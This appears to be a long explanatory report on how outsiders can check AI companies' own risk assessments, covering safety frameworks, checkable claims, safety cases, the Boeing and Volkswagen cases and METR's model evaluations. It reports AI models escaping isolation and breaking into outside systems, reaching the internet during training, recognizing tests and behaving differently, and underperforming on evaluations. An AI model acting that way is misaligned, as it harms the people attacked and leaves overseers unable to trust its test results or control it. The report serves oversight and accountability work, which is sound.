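# Independent checks on AI companies' own risk assessments: testing, regulator access, incident reports, public input and penalties for false claims

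## What AI companies claim about risk, and what makes a claim checkable

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish self-assessments of how dangerous their models are and how well they control the dangers. These assessments concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. For the most part, the company chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and decides whether to go ahead. Outsiders have to decide how much to believe the company.

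Outsiders can check a company's assessment of its own risks in five ways, provided its claims are specific enough to be shown false. Independent evaluators can test the model themselves, or use the company's internal material to review its reasoning. Regulators can demand documents and use of the model. Incident reports, whether from the company or from staff who speak up, reveal failures that no test predicted. People affected by AI systems can name harms that the company left off its list. Courts and authorities can penalize a false statement if it is material, meaning important enough to change the decision of a reasonable person relying on it.

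### The documents and their readers

The safety framework is the broadest of the documents. It is a company-wide policy on which dangers the company tests for, which thresholds matter and what it will do when a model reaches one. Twelve companies published such frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a typical example, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

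*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists other elements that most frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. Most also state an intention to use full elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do during tests.

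Some companies now keep two risk frameworks, one of their own design and one to comply with the law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework. Anthropic also has two frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade nine AI companies, notes that they define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic's compliance framework uses the statutory scale, which starts at about fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, while its own policy uses the term for extreme outcomes such as threats to human existence. When Anthropic says catastrophic risk is low, readers need to know which document the statement comes from to understand what it means.

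Two further documents apply the policy to actual models. A system card comes out with a new model and reports the company's tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, independently of any release, with its argument for how large the risks from its models are.

Company leaders are the first to read a risk assessment, and they use it to decide on training and release. Regulators and buyers read it too, regulators to see whether the company meets its duties. Stelling and colleagues point out that lawmakers increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, defines a frontier safety claim as a published assertion about a highly capable model that is liable to inform public governance,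 standards or procurement.

### Four kinds of claim

Most of the claims AI companies publish about risk fall into four kinds: what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards work, and whether the company followed its own rules. The evidence differs for each kind, and so does how much of it outsiders can examine.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI says it believes that its model Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's description, a model at this level needs no step-by-step human guidance. Given suitable tools and access, it can discover security flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems. Test results help to check such a claim about ability, together with a record of how testers elicited the model's abilities. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it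 can, but one that fails may have lacked time, tools or good instructions, so a company needs far more evidence to claim inability. Anyone can test a released model, but only the company has the unreleased versions and the variants without trained-in refusals, which the leading developers use for this kind of testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a controlled trial of how much the flagship model that the institute graded helps people do harm.

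A model's abilities don't determine what it will do in ordinary work, so testers stage situations where it could misbehave and study logs of real use. OpenAI does both before its staff may use a new model outside an isolated research environment, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Some of its tests look for specific failures, such as working around a security restriction. In others, the company replays records from its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the new model behaves. Outsiders can stage situations with a released model, but they can't see the months of internal use, where odd behavior would probably appear first.

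Claims about safeguards are the easiest to put in numbers. OpenAI states that a central control system can stop the output of its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, which a timed drill would confirm or refute. But the choice of quantity matters, because the 35 seconds cover only the time between the order and the stop. In an incident described in the same news report, nearly all the time passed before the order. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training got a limited connection to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. Outsiders can test the safeguards on a public product by attacking them, but they depend on documents to assess internal safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers,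 warns that documentation represents the intended design and gives limited insight into how a safeguard performs under stress.

The remaining kind of claim, that the company followed its own rules, takes the least science to check. The questions are factual, such as whether the company finished the tests before the release and whether leadership overruled the advisory group. Dated test records, minutes and written recommendations would settle them, but the company holds virtually all of these, and its staff are the only other witnesses. The company can also rewrite the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided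 earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Because a company can't break a promise it has already withdrawn, any claim of compliance has to state which version of the rules it refers to.

### From a vague sentence to a checkable one

"The risk is very low" is a claim about residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, so it combines claims about ability, behavior and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says a reviewer examining such a conclusion needs a specific claim, the evidence, the underlying assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. For a reader to prove the company wrong, or a court to punish it, the claim also needs to specify a model, a date, a measured quantity and a threshold.

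An invented company can show what difference each of these makes. It publishes the sentence "The risk of cyber misuse is very low."

The first repair is to specify the model and its version. Companies update models under the same name, and a result for the March version may not hold for the June version. So the sentence now refers to the version of Model K released on 2 March 2026.

Next, the company builds 40 simulated business networks and lets the model try to break into each without human help. The model succeeds in 2, so the company can replace the word "low" with a success rate of 5 percent.

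A 5 percent result is good news only if it falls below a threshold that the company set before seeing the result. Otherwise, the company could set the threshold just above whatever the model scored. Standard risk management also sets the threshold first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before any analysis. For example, the company could announce in January that it will add safeguards if the model can break into 20 percent or more of such networks.

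The size of the test now matters too. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent would score 2 or fewer out of 40 about one time in twenty. By the usual 95 percent standard, the company can therefore rule out rates above roughly 15 percent, which is below the threshold. A score of 0 out of 10 networks would have looked better but been weaker evidence. A model with a true rate of 26 percent would also fail on all 10 about one time in twenty (0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05), so that result would not have ruled out a rate above the threshold.

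The count alone does not tell a reader whether the model was unable to break in or merely refused. That takes the evidence itself: transcripts, scoring rules, the tools the model had and the number of attempts it got. Then there are the assumptions. The arithmetic above is only worth something if the 40 networks are a fair sample of real ones, and the comparison with real attackers fails if they have better tools than the testers. Finally, the company has to say when the claim stops being true. The full version might run:

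> The version of Model K released on 2 March 2026 broke into 2 of 40 simulated business networks without human help, in tests that ended on 20 February. On 10 January, we set a 20 percent success rate as the level at which we add safeguards. An outside evaluator holds the transcripts, the scoring rules and a list of the model's tools and attempts. We assume that the test networks resemble those of mid-sized firms and that attackers have no better tools than our testers had. This claim expires if we change the model or its tools, if anyone shows a success rate of 20 percent or more, or on 2 September 2026.

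In this longer version, the company claims only that a particular model fell short of a particular threshold, not that the risk is very low. But somebody could rerun the test and get a different result, and if the company had made up the count, an authority could show that it lied. It would be very hard to show that a company lied when it called a risk "very low". OpenAI's statement on Astra is partly checkable. It includes a model, a date, a threshold and a condition about tools and access, but two honest testers could interpret "many" and "well-protected" differently.

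### Safety cases

Drawing a conclusion about risk from a test result requires an argument. A safety case is a structured, written argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The main claim might be that releasing Model K will not noticeably increase successful break-ins. That claim depends on others: the model rarely succeeds alone, the safeguards turn away most people who ask it for help, and the company will notice and cut off the rest. Each of these has its own evidence and assumptions. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, readers can see which claim has failed and whether the others are enough to support the conclusion.

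*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case from a safety framework. The framework is a policy for the whole organization, while the safety case assesses one system. A developer can use a safety case to explain how it followed its framework, including the parts that require judgment, and regulators could use the same document to check compliance.

A company's main safety claim can be absolute or comparative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose from the claim that it is at least as safe as an earlier version on relevant measures. The comparative claim is easier to test because it requires only two sets of scores, without agreement on how much risk is acceptable. But it relies on the argument that the earlier version was safe, so any flaws in that argument carry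 over.

A well-organized argument can still be unsound. The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that reviewers encounter, including treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, dismissing contrary results, circular reasoning, and overconfidence that attackers will miss simple tricks. The invented company would make the first mistake if it gave its model ten quick attempts and reported that it had found nothing.

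OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after one of its research models escaped from isolation in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity. It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

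OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company controls a model from training onward, as it moves from research in isolation to use by staff and then to release. Before each move, the company reviews the model and its safeguards together, and it may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The evidence is therefore tied to a decision, but the judgment stays within OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions and a board committee oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release. A safety case would help the public only to the extent that the company let others read it.

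### How specific the published thresholds are

The Future of Life Institute examined the companies' frameworks for its Summer 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies had published one. Anthropic's got the best grade, a B-, followed by OpenAI's with a C+ and Google DeepMind's with a C. The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had only signed general commitments.

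The institute says in its summary that the frameworks "sometimes lack" quantitative thresholds, but it is harsher in its detailed findings, where it says that thresholds are "rarely quantitative" and that the public can hardly tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The grading sheets support the harsher wording. Most of the figures companies give are for the harm they want to prevent, not for the test result that should make them act.

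| Company | Severe harm, in figures | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage (compliance framework) | Levels of ability in words; a partly numerical test for automated research |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Levels of ability in words, with no clear link to specific tests; a more numerical baseline for the Critical level in AI research |
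| Google DeepMind | None | Levels of ability in words |
| Meta | None | Benchmark scores for two of three cyber outcomes; partly numerical for loss of control; no specific thresholds disclosed for chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | No procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision |

When a company gives a figure for deaths, the public learns how bad an outcome it has in mind, but nobody can check a model against that figure before the outcome happens. A trigger based on a test score can be checked in advance, but companies publish few of these. Meta's benchmark scores for cyberattacks show that a company can publish such a trigger, at least in a field where success is easy to score.

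Companies have reasonable grounds for avoiding precise risk thresholds, but those grounds support using provisional numbers with their assumptions stated alongside. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without stable scientific consensus, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that without technical standards, even two careful evaluators may produce results that can't be compared. A precise threshold on a poor test would give false comfort, and developers might end up training to the test. Still, if a company moves a published threshold from 20 percent to 40, everyone can see the change and ask for the reason, whereas outsiders can't see when it starts to interpret "meaningful assistance" more loosely.

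The institute's graders could not independently verify individual claims, and better thresholds would not change that. They worked mainly from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

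## Why a company's own assessment is not enough

A company's assessment of its own models can mislead readers even when nobody at the company lies. The company knows far more than its readers, gains from a favorable answer, and chooses which tests to run and report. It can also make honest mistakes that nobody else can notice. When the assessment is wrong, people outside the company bear much of the harm.

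### Five reasons for doubt

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed the records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organization's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Members of Congress asked for details. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic did not fully answer which period, models and types of test its search of 141,006 runs covered, or what the models' reasoning showed. Readers of the disclosure can't look up the answers themselves because the records are in Anthropic's own files.

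Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its 2025 pilot risk report because they could help people misuse models or would give away commercial secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details should stay confidential, so they doubt that publishing more can close the information gap. Readers can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a company's test, whether the result holds elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news.

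The company also has a stake in the result of its assessment, because a release brings revenue and a lead over rivals, and a finding of danger would delay it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and collectively explain away warnings.

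The same stake can affect how a company sets its thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its models may significantly help would-be makers of such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, but Anthropic both chose it and benefits from it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies should honor a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

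Companies also choose which tests to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, warns that selective testing and disclosure could come to affect safety results. It adds that developers' reports often don't convey the limits of their tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a problem for any system that relies on companies to inform the public, and recommends outside audits as one remedy.

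Honest mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews did not reveal the problem. Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, and it has since changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low". When it searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

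The break-ins during cybersecurity tests also went unnoticed at first. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered them only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

Finally, a company doesn't pay for most of the damage it might cause. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimates that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. That implies the event itself would cost tens of trillions, and a company can't lose more than it owns. If it weighs only its own losses, even a competent and honest company will spend too little looking for dangers.

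### Lies, selection and honest mistakes

A company can write "The model is below the threshold" when it is lying, reporting results selectively, or mistaken. To expose a lie, someone has to compare the claim with the company's records or talk to its staff. Penalties help by discouraging companies from lying.

If a company published only some of its test results, comparing them with its records may reveal no errors, since every published number can be accurate. An outsider would need a list of all the tests the company ran, including unpublished ones, or would have to choose the tests.

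When a company makes an honest mistake, its records may contain the same error as its report. An auditor who compared Anthropic's February report with its logs would have found no unfiltered traffic, because the logs showed none. Penalties for lying do little here, because the staff believed what they wrote. It takes someone who starts from different assumptions, or an incident, to reveal the mistake.

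### What a favorable report is worth

An invented example shows how little a favorable report can change the estimated risk. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models exceed a danger threshold, so before any company reports, each model has a 20 percent chance of being above it. Companies report "below" for 95 percent of the models that are below the threshold and for 60 percent of those above it.

A company can wrongly clear many dangerous models without lying about any test result. Suppose a single test wrongly clears a dangerous model 26 percent of the time. If the company runs three such tests with independent errors and publishes a favorable result whenever it gets one, it will clear about 60 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.595).

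| Evidence, all of it "below" | Dangerous models cleared, of 200 | Other models cleared, of 800 | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's report | 120 | 760 | 120 / 880 = 13.6% |
| Company's report and an independent test | 24 | 684 | 24 / 708 = 3.4% |
| Company's report and a tester who leans on the company's data | 84 | 684 | 84 / 768 = 10.9% |

The company's report lowers the chance of danger only from 20 percent to 13.6 percent. The independent test in the next row gives the result "below" for 90 percent of models below the danger threshold and, wrongly, for 20 percent of those above it. Even with that error rate, it lowers the chance from 13.6 percent to 3.4 percent.

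The example works only if the 20 percent error rate holds among the 120 dangerous models the company has already cleared. A tester who uses the company's data, tools and instructions will tend to miss what the company missed. If that tester wrongly clears 70 percent of the 120, the chance falls only to 10.9 percent. It falls below 5 percent only if the tester wrongly clears fewer than 30 percent of them.

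These error rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for AI companies. Two older industries show what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's account of its own product.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the airplane's nose down. Boeing had allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor and expected pilots to cope with any malfunction, although most of them did not know the system existed.

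*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff found that in 2013 Boeing decided not to emphasize MCAS as a new function, because it feared higher costs and more work on certification and training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed, and the committee found no evidence that the agency heard about it. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within 4 seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA, and no rule required it to.

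In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees representing the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS. Both later played a part in the crashes.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

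The Boeing case most resembles AI in its incentives. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and its staff felt schedule pressure. No single check would have caught everything, because the failures included both an honest but wrong assumption about pilots and a decision to withhold a bad test result.

Boeing needed a certificate for the 737 MAX, and the FAA could have refused it under rules that were decades older than the plane. AI developers have far fewer agreed technical standards to meet, so outsiders have less to check their assessments against. AI is easier to check in one respect, because anyone with an account can probe a released model, whereas pilots were unlikely to look for a system they didn't know existed.

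### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen deliberately deceived its regulators. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The manufacturer submits test results from a published driving cycle, a description of the emissions controls and a signed statement. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized the driving cycle and kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed. Volkswagen admitted these facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which covers about 585,000 vehicles sold from 2009 to 2015.

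Some Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006 and took their concerns to a supervisor, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road. Volkswagen updated the software to detect tests better by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, and told customers the update was an improvement.

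Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring three cars on the road instead of in a laboratory. Two of them emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount, but the measurements did not reveal the cause. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014, and the company spent more than a year giving California's regulator false explanations. The regulators ran more tests, asked increasingly specific questions and threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee told them, against instructions, that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted the cheating two weeks later. It eventually agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.5 billion.

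An AI model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessments of how its models behave, while Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them much more if a model really is dangerous. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. A fine for lying doesn't prevent that, so testers need situations the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

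The university researchers could also compare their measurements with a numerical legal limit, an advantage that AI testers often lack. Anyone could understand what 40 times the nitrogen oxide limit meant. An outsider who tests a model against a threshold written in words can get a worrying result and still have to argue about whether the model crossed it.

### What companies do better than outsiders

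Companies have the best evidence about their own models. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for outside audits, concede that outsiders often lack the access they need to assess risk. No outsider could have searched 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts without the company's help. Companies also see a model while it is still in training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that a bug in one dataset was training a model to do the bad things it was only supposed to report. The company fixed the bug and restarted training from an earlier point, long before an outside tester would normally have seen the model.

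Companies can also act fastest. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, The Next Web reported. But it needed the tip, because the route had been open for several weeks.

Companies sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters, which nobody outside the company seems to have known about. It also published a review, written by one of its own models, that described one section of the August report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Mowshowitz was skeptical of these reports at first but now welcomes them, on the assumption that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst.

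Such admissions deserve more weight than reassurances. In the invented example, companies report "above" for 80 of the 200 dangerous models and for 40 of the other 800. An unfavorable report therefore raises the chance of danger from 20 percent to 67 percent, a much larger change than a favorable report produces. This is a good reason to use self-assessments as a source of warnings, but a weaker reason to believe a company that says the risk is low, since published admissions don't show how many problems the company kept to itself. Candid reports can also contain weak reasoning. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

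### What outside checks must add

An outside check is most useful when its errors differ from the company's. The tester should therefore choose at least some of the tests, build some of the tools and decide in advance what counts as a failure. Financial independence also matters, because a tester who hopes for another contract benefits from a favorable result, as the company does.

Reviewers need to see more than the evidence a company selects for them, including raw transcripts, abandoned tests and redacted passages. For the investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and to let employees share confidential information. With such access, a reviewer can look for cases the company missed as well as study the ones it reported.

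When a company has a reason to hide something, someone outside it must be able to demand an answer. University researchers could show that Volkswagen's cars emitted too much pollution, but only regulators could threaten to keep its next models off the market. The employee who finally told the regulators the truth had to defy instructions, so staff also need a safe way to speak to outsiders.

All of these checks still start from a list of dangers, which the company usually writes. Anthropic's February report did not mention the contractor platforms because nobody had thought of them as a risk. People who use AI systems, work with them or live with their effects may notice harms that neither the company nor its testers thought to look for.

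## Independent testing of models and safeguards

Independent evaluators can test a model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it. They check claims about its abilities by giving it tasks, and claims about its safeguards by trying to get past them. If they choose their own tasks, they may catch what the company missed. But they usually depend on the company for access, and often for much of their information.

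### The steps of a test

The evaluator and the company first agree on a question and, ideally, on the result that would count as dangerous. Company thresholds often make this difficult. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says a model would cross its threshold for automated AI research if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had dramatically sped up the company's progress. No test score corresponds to either condition, so an evaluator can only test related abilities and argue from the results.

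Anthropic's biology threshold has the same gap. In one exercise, teams worked on biology problems with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the higher biology threshold, but asks what estimate would have counted as crossing it.

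After gaining access to a model, the evaluator tries to elicit its full capabilities. The model's score depends on its tools, its instructions, the number of attempts and how much text it may process, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an RNA sequence design task with two hours of tool use and a million tokens. It then raised the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens, and added eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so an evaluator who had stopped after the two-hour version would have underestimated it.

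Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with people who had already done the RNA task. Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that grades the task, had given it to 57 of the strongest candidates in the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one threshold at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the top score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold both in designing sequences and in predicting how they would perform, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the top human score.

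An earlier model can also serve as the baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That number does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

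The evaluator then has to decide what the score means. One of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic grading may pass designs that would not work in a living cell and reject some that might. When grading can err in both directions, neither a high nor a low score is strong evidence of how dangerous a model is.

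Finally, the evaluator writes a report. Readers need to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, with what access, on which tasks and against which baseline. They also need to know what the evaluator could not see, who paid for the evaluation, and who could edit the report.

### What each kind of access can show

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 evaluations up to November 2025, including three that METR did without involving any company. All three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. If a model stays on the company's servers, outsiders can use the public product but need the company's permission for anything more, unless a law compels access.

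| Access | What an evaluator can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get from the product, and whether attacks get past its safeguards | The model's full ability, which refusals can hide, and anything about unreleased models |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards | Whether the safeguards on the released product work |
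| Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working out an answer | Whether the model misunderstood a task, refused it or suspected a test | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples | Whether some extra training brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals | What the model does for people who cannot retrain it |
| Model internals, the numbers inside the network as it runs | Signs of suspicion or deception that do not appear in the text | Whether the evaluator has interpreted the signs correctly |

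A company that claims its model *cannot* help with a weapon needs tests on a version without safeguards, because otherwise a refusal may be mistaken for inability. Even this version can understate what the model can do. Anthropic found that its version of Mythos 5.1 without trained-in refusals still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and it suspects that this version has somewhat worse scientific judgment than the released one.

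To check claims about safeguards, a tester has to attack the product that the public will use, with every filter switched on. Testing a model by fine-tuning it matters most when people can download the model, since anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Fine-tuning can also help testers check whether a model that did badly on a test performed below its ability.

Evaluators want to see a model's reasoning mainly to interpret its behavior. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, describes reading this reasoning as a primary way to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested. This method may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

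### Three jobs for an outside assessor

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outsiders' work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. These provide very different evidence, but a company that used any one of them can truthfully say that it used outside testers.

To confirm a company's findings, an assessor can rerun the company's own tests, check whether they measure the right thing, or follow the company's argument from its results to its conclusion. Rerunning a test can expose errors in the code or scoring, or show that a small change in wording alters the result. But the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and even then the model's answers vary between runs. Reviewing the method can reveal that a biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, but it can't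 find a bug that appears only when someone runs the test.

Assessors make their checks more robust by using their own methods, such as designing new tasks or attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. This makes their errors less likely to match the company's. If they only rerun the company's test, they can repeat its flaws and get the same wrong score.

Supplementation means giving the company outside expertise or labor. For example, Anthropic has used biology tests developed with specialist organizations such as SecureBio. Such help can improve a self-assessment considerably, especially in a field where the company has few experts. But it gives readers less reason to trust the result than a robustness test would, because the company still decides how to use the work.

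The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models near one might benefit from robustness tests as well. As an industry body, it has an interest in keeping the requirements light. It also assumes that somebody knows how far the model is from the threshold, which is often in dispute.

### METR's evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 before its release to find out how much the model could contribute to AI research and development. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access, with the model's reasoning visible. In its summary, published on 1 September, METR (2026) says it based its assessment primarily on background knowledge about earlier models and on information from Anthropic. That information consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who tracks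 AI research ability. Another source, which METR could not disclose, made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

METR's own tests complemented this material. It ran three:

- *Budget NanoGPT Speedrun*, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible
- *Sunlight*, an open-ended research project that ends in a written report
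- *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, a set of problems in judging arguments

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Anthropic's previous models on the Speedrun, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks. The model remained below human experts on the other two tests, which require more judgment. METR argued that real AI research depends heavily on judgment, because researchers must decide what to try when experiments are expensive and feedback is scarce. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

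Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, based mainly on its staff's extensive use of the model in their own work. The two conclusions are not fully independent, because METR drew on Anthropic's scores and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also says that its work was not meant to verify that Anthropic complied with any specific threshold in its policies. The evaluation is evidence about the model's research ability, but not proof that Anthropic applied its own rules correctly.

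METR (2026) published its summary for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day of the model's release, but the observations in it date from 23 September. METR judged the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 (the version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards for general use) on tasks with easily verified results. It again relied mainly on the Speedrun and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR considered full automation of AI research unlikely, but was uncertain.

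METR refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for its broader view, which draws on far more internal information. Ten days with a model can reveal a lot about which research tasks it can do. But an evaluator has to study the company to find out whether AI is already speeding up its research, because that depends on what hundreds of people and many copies of several models achieve over months.

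### A government test of cyberattacks

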